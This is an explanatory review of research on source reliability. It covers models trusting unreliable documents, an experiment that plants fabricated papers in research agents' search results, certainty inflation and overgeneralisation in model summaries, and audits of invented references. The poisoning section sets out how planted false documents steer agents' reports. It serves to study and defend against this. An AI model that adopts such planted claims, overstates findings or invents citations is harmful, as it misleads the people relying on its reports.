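Research agents often have to answer a question from the only source they have found. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy, covers this case. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. They labeled each document with its supposed source and instructed models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

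The test has three tasks. In the first, a model answers a question when only an unreliable document contains the answer. In the second, it chooses between a reliable and an unreliable document that disagree. In the third, it writes a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The table gives the range of failure rates across sources for three of the models.

| Failure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
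|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from an unreliable document alone | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Did not give the reliable document's answer | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Put the unreliable document's fact in the summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When two documents disagreed, the models usually chose the better one, so they could tell which was better. But GPT-4o and o3 still took a government agency's budget or staff numbers from a fan fiction story almost every time when it was their only source. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at choosing between documents, but the reasoning helped less with summaries. In one case, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and should be used only if another document confirmed it, but its summary then included a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

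The highest failure rates for summaries involved Reddit, but using Reddit isn't always a mistake, because it is sometimes accurate. Without Reddit, the rates were 20–46% for GPT-4o, 5–25% for Gemini and 41–56% for o3. Ahdritz and Kleiman used invented documents, but they found similar weaknesses with real news articles. When an article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site gave different versions of an inserted detail, GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29% of the time. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

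### False documents in a research agent's search results

The experiments described so far gave models a short text to read, whereas Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whole research agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. Their system, MisKnow-Agent, writes documents that support a specific false conclusion. One document describes a made-up new feature in a chemistry program, with claims that it improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. The researchers checked that every target conclusion was false, then inserted the documents into the agents' search results without publishing them online.

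The experiment used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A final report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without planted documents, but 54.7% failed on average when one was planted.

The timing of the false document made a large difference:

| When the false documents appeared | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
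|---|---|
| In the first search results | 40.5% |
| In later searches, if relevant to the query | 44.2% |
| In the last search results before writing | 85.5% |

An agent that finds a false claim early can still look for better evidence or drop the claim, but one that finds it just before writing has no searches left to check it. Part of the difference between the last two rows may come from exposure rather than timing, because the last search always returned the false documents, while the searches in the middle returned them only when they matched the query. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version in which the agent had to check documents that it found late before writing.

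The researchers also wrote the same false conclusion in four formats. Agents adopted it in 61.0% of reports when it looked like a paper, compared with 53.0% for a blog post, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. Attributing the paper to a little-known publisher instead of a prestigious institution lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The agents responded to a source's apparent authority, but even more to whether it looked like a paper. The papers were also more detailed than the social media posts, which may explain some of the effect of format.

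Adding more false documents made little difference. The average rate rose from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three, then fell slightly with four and five. Schuster and colleagues found a stronger effect of repetition, perhaps because their models always saw an opposing claim. Many of the false conclusions here concerned things that don't exist, and few web pages are likely to deny that a feature nobody has heard of exists. One document may be enough when nothing contradicts it. A planted document can also mislead models when the truth is available. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a 100-task test, adding one false document that stated an answer directly cut the accuracy of strong models by 66–88 percentage points. The agents often found the true records too, but these gave the answer only indirectly.

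Google's Gemini Deep Research made the same kind of mistake. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when three documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions, but in only 8% when the supposed publishers were obscure. The number of documents also affected Gemini more than the open-source agents. Its rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as the user's own files, which an agent may reasonably give more weight.

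Five models with web search had each identified every one of these documents as misleading when they checked it separately, but only because the researchers had thrown out any document that a model failed to identify. The result shows that the false claims could be checked, but not how often a model would catch a typical one, so it isn't directly comparable to the gap between detection and use in the workplace chats.

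Checking reduced how often DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion but did not eliminate the problem. Without checking, DeerFlow adopted it in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructing DeerFlow to treat information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it lowered this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%, and using both methods lowered it to 15–62%. The checking agent searched the same collection as DeerFlow, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

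### Recognising the better source and relying on it

Models can often tell which of two sources is better, at least when the difference is obvious. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) report that models vary greatly in how much this affects their answers. Their test, which includes some of the newest models, presents two sources that disagree about a fact. The model is told that one source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in only 4 of 8. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record. In a separate conversation, they ask which answer it would choose, then swap the two records and ask again.

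If nothing else favours either answer, the two records give odds of (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1, for the answer from the better source. A model that has to choose should therefore always pick that answer, and swapping the records should change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
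| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol always used that information. The failures aren't simply a matter of age, since Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, did not use the records at all.

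Zhang and colleagues also found that models can tell copies from independent evidence if the text states where each report came from. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the choice by 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same report changed it by 6. When the second person's report came from a separate observation, the choice changed by 59 points. The same comparison between a shared and a separate observation gave 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. The models that were swayed by repeated tables in *Whose Facts Win?* were older and weren't told where the claims came from. Even GPT-6 Sol wasn't consistent. In a different set of scenarios, where the sources' records and the quality of the evidence also varied, independence changed its choices by less than 1 point.

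Telling a model how to weigh evidence can help it use the information it has. In Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the sources' records originally changed the choice by only 1 and 5 points. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect to 26 and 14 points, and arranging them in a structured record made little further difference. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence, as formal grading systems do, raised it to about 65 points in both models. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, ignored the sources' records whatever the researchers added. The scenarios, however, supplied facts that a research agent would have to find for itself, because web pages rarely show how often their authors have been right or which survey a figure came from.

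## Experiments on what happens to certainty when models restate a finding

A model that relies on the right source can still overstate what the source found. In the invented vendor survey, 72 of 120 customers said the tool "may have" saved them time. A writer can make that result sound much stronger without changing any numbers. The second row of the table uses another invented finding from the vendor, that its most frequent users were the most likely to report saving time.

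| Change | Close to the survey | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | The tool may have saved these customers time | The tool saved these customers time |
| Association turned into cause | Frequent use was associated with reported savings | Frequent use causes savings |
| Sample turned into population | 60% of the surveyed customers saw a possible saving | 60% of firms saw a possible saving |
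| Past result turned into general truth | Most of these customers thought the tool may have helped | Customers think the tool helps |
| Result turned into advice | Most of these customers thought the tool may have helped | Firms should buy the tool |

The first change makes the wording more confident. The others extend the claim to a cause, a wider group, another time or a decision. Researchers have mostly tested confidence and breadth separately.

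### Measuring a change in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of confidence. The test used 397 single-sentence findings from published research and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge, a word such as "could" or "suggests" that signals doubt. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

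For an original text x and a rewrite y, the difference in certainty is

δ = c(y) − c(x)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. It therefore counts falls as well as rises, and a slight change counts as much as a large one.

Scoring certainty one sentence at a time works badly. An existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly without being told which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They asked twice, swapping the order of the texts, and counted the pair as unchanged if the two answers favored different texts.

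To check this judge, 129 people compared texts from a set of 240 pairs. They often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the group's average view, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore about as good as one careful reader, but readers don't agree on many of the differences it reports.

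The judge may also report changes that aren't there. In a preliminary test, an earlier version compared 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. It reported a rise in 9 and a fall in 4, a false alarm rate of 13%. It caught about 95% of deliberate changes. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower a measured rate of 37.5% to about 30%. The correction should be smaller if some of the "equal" pairs differed slightly, which is possible.

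### How often models changed certainty

The first three columns of figures give certainty distortion. The last two give the number of rises for each fall, averaged over both tasks in each field.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
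| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Belem and colleagues report that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Claude, Gemini and Qwen fit that description in both fields. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but on X-rays it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-rays. Of the judge's 13 false alarms, 9 were rises and 4 were falls. A bias towards rises could explain a little of the imbalance, but 13 cases are too few to be sure that the judge has one.

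A hedged sentence has more room to become certain than a confident one, so models might raise certainty more often than they lower it simply because the original sentences were very cautious. To rule that out, the researchers compared the most hedged quarter of the scientific sentences with the most confident quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50–75% of the hedged sentences and lowered it in only 20–50% of the confident ones.

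Most of the changes were slight. Distortion in the news task was 44–75% when Belem and colleagues counted every detectable change in certainty, but 4.3–15.6% when they counted only answers of "clearly". Clear rises in certainty still outnumbered clear falls in four of the five models.

The news task had higher rates of added certainty partly because some models copied the style of science journalism. Claude and Gemini often began with phrases such as "Researchers have" and chose stronger verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "we find". Shortening also contributed, since hedges are easy to cut, but several models still made the finding more certain in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

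The five models are mostly small and cheap, so the researchers repeated the news task with larger ones. Distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version, at 46.1%, but it usually erred in the other direction, raising certainty in 15.1% of rewrites and lowering it in 31.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the opposite, raising certainty in 49.9% and lowering it in 19.6%. All the models tested changed the certainty of claims, but not all of them raised it more often than they lowered it. None of these models is among the newest.

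Research agents usually condense whole documents, and the evidence that models inflate certainty is stronger for this task but less well checked. Belem and colleagues had the original five models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarise each in one sentence, as in a literature review. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by a ratio of between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. No people checked the judge's work on this task, but the tendency towards greater certainty is consistent with the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found in research agents' reports.

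### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

An agent's claims can become less well supported as it searches more, and repeated rewriting can change how certain a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase every sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for five rewrites in total. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first rewrite, and later rewrites changed it little.

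For X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. In one chain, the original sentence said there "could be" a little fluid around the lungs. The rewrites changed this first to "may be present" and then to "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so more hedges were left to remove after the first rewrite. The researchers didn't test whether this caused the difference between the two kinds of sentences.

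The share of sentences that became more certain grew more slowly than the chain formula predicts. The formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, after five rewrites. Inflated sentences rarely went back, so the actual figure was probably lower because some sentences are much easier to inflate than others. A single rewrite can inflate most of the easy ones, and a later writer can't restore the missing "may" without going back to the source.

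*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer chains, though it measured factual accuracy rather than certainty. Models translated short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. Another model then checked how many of the facts in each version matched the original. One news story was originally about a driver who was fined because slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after an accident with a large rock and an explosion.

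Texts translated through French, German or Dutch lost facts slowly, while those translated through Thai lost them fastest. In the hardest chains, each round passed through four languages, with a choice of two models at each step. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only 5.4% of the facts still matched. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and few real claims pass through anything like 50 steps. The results are therefore better evidence of how errors can build up than of how much a typical citation chain loses.

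### Conclusions that become too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models' summaries draw broader conclusions than the original texts. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: unquantified statements about a whole category ("the drug helps patients"), results stated in the present tense, and recommendations. They compared the share of summaries and the share of original texts that contained at least one.

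Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The difference of 45 percentage points is the model's rate of overgeneralisation. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, the rate was 69 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for DeepSeek, 21 for ChatGPT-4.5, 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of Llama's summaries seriously changed a study's finding about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The study found that the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were taking certain other treatments or none. Llama called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, without mentioning the 26-week period or the placebo.

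Other changes in the count are trivial. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about weight-loss surgery in which "was associated" became "is associated". In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that switched from past to present tense, so a change of tense could be enough to count. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified. They measured departures from the original wording, including harmless ones, and didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broad statements.

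The paper's larger multiples are also easy to misread. It reports that Llama's tendency to generalise was 39 times that of the abstracts, but 39 is a ratio of odds. Broad conclusions appeared in 89% of Llama's summaries and 20% of the abstracts, so they were about 4.5 times as common in the summaries.

No independent team appears to have replicated the study. A related experiment, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that models rated unquantified scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such claims for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. This suggests that the preference persists in a newer model, but it doesn't show how often that model overgeneralises when it summarises a paper.

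### What instructions and settings changed

Asking models for accuracy can make them overgeneralise more. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation rose from 26 to 67 points and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Across all the models, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though the plausible range was from an 11% increase to more than triple. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this.

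Belem and colleagues first told the models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate. This reduced changes in certainty, but the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Adding an instruction to preserve the original degree of certainty made rises and falls about equally common. With all three instructions, the average share of rewrites that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instructions therefore did more to balance the direction of the changes than to prevent them. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change its certainty, but have not yet tested this.

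The experiments gave conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Mohamed and colleagues also found that low temperatures preserved more facts. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, however, temperature 0 increased distortion by 9–20%, mostly by raising certainty. The experiments used different models and measured different things, and less random wording can still be consistently too confident. We don't yet have good grounds for recommending a low temperature to prevent these distortions, and many chat products don't let users change the setting.

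### Comparison with press releases and human-written news

People also overstate findings, at a rate that Belem and colleagues put at around 30%, citing several studies of science news. The main ones compare press releases and news stories with the papers behind them. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities. They rated causal wording on a seven-level scale, from no statement through "associated with", "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They counted a press release as exaggerated if its wording scored higher than the paper's.

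By that standard, 33% of press releases about observational studies exaggerated the causal claim. Of those in the analysis of advice, 40% gave stronger advice than the paper, and 36% of those about animal or laboratory research claimed more relevance to humans than the paper did. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) later examined journals' press releases and found lower rates of 21% for causal claims and 23% for advice. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found exaggerated causal claims in 27%.

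These rates depend heavily on which changes count. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) counted only moves to "can cause" or "causes", because readers don't consistently rank "may cause" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". By a similar definition, the rate for the 2011 university press releases drops from 33% to 19%. The newer press releases had rates of 28% in 2014 and 13% in 2015. "About 30%" is a fair round figure for press releases on the finer scale, but it is too high for most results on the coarser one.

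Findings can already be exaggerated in the original paper. Bratton and colleagues found causal claims in an estimated 40% of 168 papers that had only observational data. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used software to classify 81,132 conclusions and found causal claims in 31%. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. Models may have removed hedges while helping people write, but the comparison can't show that they caused the fall.

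The human rates measure how many press releases exaggerated, while Belem and colleagues count any change in a sentence, including a drop in certainty, so 30% and 75% are not directly comparable. They also ran the same judge on human-written news versions of their scientific findings, and it found distortion in 23.9%, compared with 44–75% for the models. The comparison somewhat favours the human writers, because the researchers had kept only findings whose news version closely matched the original. The journalists were also writing whole articles and weren't following the instructions given to the models.

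Peters and Chin-Yee made a closer comparison, using human and model summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for other experts, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Both comparisons suggest that models change findings more than careful human writers do, though neither shows how models compare with a university press office.

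In the studies of news, stories also tended to share the exaggerations and caveats of the press release, which was the first restatement of the finding. In the 2011 university sample, 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it hadn't. In the combined data on universities and journals, the odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times as high when the press release had one, and press releases with caveats were no less likely to get coverage. These are correlations, but they suggest that the vendor's hedge would have been more likely to reach the final report if the blogger had kept it.

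## Counts of invented references in published papers

An invented reference cites work that doesn't exist. This is the easiest fault to count because software can look up millions of titles and list the ones it can't find. Several teams did this in 2026. Their results differ less than they appear to, partly because some teams counted invented references and others counted papers containing at least one.

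If a share r of all references is invented and each paper has n references, the share of papers with at least one invented reference is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

as long as the invented references fall on papers at random. With 40 references per paper, one invented reference in 1,000 would affect about 4% of papers. In practice, invented references tend to cluster, so fewer papers have one.

### The largest estimate

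In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues' software compared each cited title with two large databases of scholarly work and matched 95.1%. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles the software had misread. After correcting for this, 1.54% remained, and the researchers looked these up in Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, for instance because no database lists them. The researchers therefore don't label any single reference as invented. They measured how often references failed to match before people used language models widely, and counted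 only the later increase above that rate.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Together, these come to about 12,700 invented references a month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. The data ended in August, so the total for 2025 assumes the trend continued until December. The researchers also checked only a tenth of PubMed Central's papers, so most of the total is scaled up from a sample.

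The estimate depends on the baseline staying constant. If ordinary failures to match had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, about a quarter of the arXiv excess and more than a third of the PubMed Central excess would not be due to invented references. Such a rise could have happened if authors now cite more preprints that are too new for the databases.

The method can also miss invented references. It checks only titles, so it accepts a real title with the wrong authors. It also accepts the title of a work nobody can find if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would count as real.

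### The Lancet audit and its units

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other large count as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they screened 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They could check the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

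According to news reports, invented references rose from about 4 to 56.9 "per 10,000 papers". As Tay, a librarian in Singapore, explains, these figures count the invented references themselves, though they could easily be mistaken for the share of papers containing them. That share rose from 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 to 1 in 277, or 36 per 10,000, in the first seven weeks of 2026. The two figures for 2026 are consistent if affected papers had about 1.6 invented references each.

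The audit also found a 57% higher rate in review articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the rates as 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers. These are almost certainly rates of papers with invented references, although *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, a Chinese-language interview with Topaz by 林 (2026), treats them as the number of invented references per 10,000 papers. The whole audit found 16.4 invented references per 10,000 papers, so about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews for the interview's reading to be correct. It found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which would require only about 13% to be reviews.

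Reviews also tend to have longer reference lists, as Topaz points out in the interview. This gives each review more chances to contain an invented reference, so the higher rate doesn't show that a given reference in a review is less reliable.

According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. They had acted on about 45. The percentage is high partly because some of the papers were only weeks old, so publishers had had little time to act on them.

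Topaz and colleagues classed 4,046 references as invented. They checked 500 records and estimate that 91% of the 4,046, or about 3,700, really were invented. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, complained that their letter lacks "considerable details about the methods" (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

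The audit did not estimate how many invented references it missed, and it may have missed most of them. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed record, so the audit could include an invented reference only if that reference carried another article's identifier. An author, an AI tool or a publisher's software might have attached it. The audit skipped the 23% of references without an identifier, and a reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that these probably include the most blatant fakes.

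This may explain most of the gap between the two large counts. The *Lancet* audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 works out at roughly 0.013% of the references it could check. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about 20 times as high. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' is a broader estimate with more room for error in both directions.

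The news coverage also contains errors. Retraction Watch swaps two digits in the total, giving it as 4,406, and CIDRAP calls the letter a systematic review.

### Counts at computer science conferences

Smaller counts are easier to trust in one respect, because people looked up the references that the software had flagged. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on computational linguistics. It found 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At the last of the six conferences, the share of such papers reached 3.7%. It checked only references that appeared to cite arXiv or the field's own conferences, so the true numbers are probably higher.

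*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found at least one invalid citation in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The invalid citations include 136 that give wrong details for real works, such as an incorrect title, and 603 that nobody could trace. Some of the untraceable works may exist but not be public.

The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rate at the conferences was therefore already more than half the 2025 level before ChatGPT.

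*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, has the most recent count. It reports 3 invented references in papers from the main US conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

| Count | Literature | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | References | 0.39% |
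| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | References | 0.27% |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central (open access), early 2026 | Papers with at least one | 0.36% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2025 | Papers with at least one | 2.59% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security, 2025 | Papers with at least one, including wrong details | 1.61% |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, 2026 | Papers with at least one | 2.3% |

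### How 17% became 0.14%

İlter (2026) reported a much higher figure in *The 17% Gap* but later withdrew it. The first version of this preprint, posted in January 2026, examined 50 surveys of AI research and reported that 17.0% of their citations (939 of 5,514) could not be traced. After a reader asked about it, İlter repeated the audit with a different method. The second version, posted in November, instead reports that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented or probably invented. None of the 939 citations flagged in January was among the 13.

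The first audit took its references from PDF files, and text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces. When the space after a DOI (the permanent identifier that a publisher gives an article) disappeared, İlter's software read the DOI and the following text as one identifier, which didn't work. That happened in 116 of the 154 citations that the first version had labelled as having broken or invented identifiers. In another 33, the software had cut the identifier short.

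Citations without a working identifier went through a title search. The software scored each result from 0 to 100:

similarity = 100 × (1 − d / L)

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. A citation counted as untraceable if its best score was below 50. Citations to real works often scored that low when their text was garbled. Some of the "citations" were pieces of tables and captions. Of the 939, 208 matched nothing in the surveys' reference lists.

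The software had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. Those 16 contained a third of all the references, including 9 of the 13 that turned out to be invented or probably invented. The first audit therefore missed those 9, although it flagged hundreds of real works.

For the second version, İlter used the source files in which authors had written the surveys. These files store each reference as a separate entry, so the software doesn't have to infer where one ends. The software confirmed 652 of the original 939 as real works. İlter then reviewed the doubtful cases by hand.

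A careful reader could have doubted the 17% in January, because the first version attributed 78.5% of the 939 to faults in reading the PDFs and called only 48 pure hallucinations. But the 17% was in the title, and the abstract described it as citations that "cannot be resolved to any digital object".

İlter had also projected that if each generation of surveys copies its references from the last and loses 17% of them, half become untraceable after 3.7 generations. At a loss of 0.14%, the same formula gives about 480 generations. The second version withdraws this projection too.

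Rare faults are hard to count because even a small error rate in the method can produce more false alarms than there are faults. Suppose 0.14% of references are invented, and a checker flags all of them along with 1% of the real ones. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, and seven out of eight flagged references will be real. Hand checks in the conference counts removed many such false alarms. Xu and colleagues confirmed 29% of the citations their software flagged, after 16 assistants spent about a month checking them. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in only 10% of the flagged papers.

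The 0.14% figure is rough. With 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.25%, and it should be wider because the cases cluster in a few papers. No second person checked İlter's verdicts, and İlter based most of them on automatically retrieved records and personal knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. These problems could plausibly change the result by a factor of two or three, but not 100.

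No later paper is known to have relied on the 17% figure. Zhao and colleagues, writing four months after the first version of *The 17% Gap*, don't cite it. But copies circulated. A web page about the paper, saved in May 2026, includes an AI-generated summary stating that language models introduce citation errors into scientific writing. İlter hadn't measured whether the surveys' authors used AI, and the original abstract had only suggested AI use as an explanation. A research agent that retrieved this page would find a more confident claim than the original and no sign of the correction.

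### References assembled from real parts

Many of the references İlter confirmed as invented are "chimeric", meaning they combine parts of real publications that don't belong together. A typical one refers to a real method, so a reader may recognise the acronym, and its DOI may begin with the right publisher's code.

Such a reference can pass a title check if its title is close enough to the real title. İlter found that chimeric references can score between 50 and 85 on the similarity scale, which a simple tool would treat as a minor discrepancy. Others had titles so different that the search did not find the real work, so there was no author list to compare.

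Checking identifiers isn't enough either. Two chimeric references carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. In an example from Sakai and colleagues, a reference to a non-existent paper on language learning links to a real paper about an unrelated language model. A tool that tests only whether the link works would pass this reference. A better tool would check that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same record.

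Reference checks can produce false accusations. Of 828 mismatched references that Denny and colleagues examined by hand, 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. İlter found a *Nature* article credited to "Jo, A.", which looks like an invented author. The name resembles that of the article's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so software that collects publication details probably picked up the wrong credit.

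### AI, paper mills and indexing changes

None of these studies can show who or what produced a particular reference. The evidence that AI caused the rise comes from when it happened and in which papers.

Both large counts place the start of the steepest rise in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have taken 100–200 days to get through journals. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which don't have to wait for a journal, so publication delays can't fully explain the timing. They suggest that the rise began when AI tools started to search the web and put together citations. If so, giving models access to real sources did not stop invented references from reaching papers, but the researchers didn't test this.

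The researchers also estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Invented references were more common in fields with more AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more signs of it. But people who rely on AI may differ in other ways. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on similar papers without them. Inexperienced authors might make more mistakes with or without AI, although that alone wouldn't explain a sudden rise.

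Models can produce such references. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for papers in 40 areas of computer science, between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. Topaz told 林 that he began his audit after a chatbot he was using to polish a commentary added an invented reference. He missed it when he checked the citations, but a journal editor caught it.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are another possible cause. The *Lancet* audit found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. But 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.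 This pattern suggests that authors accept a few of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. Paper mills can also use AI, so the two causes overlap.

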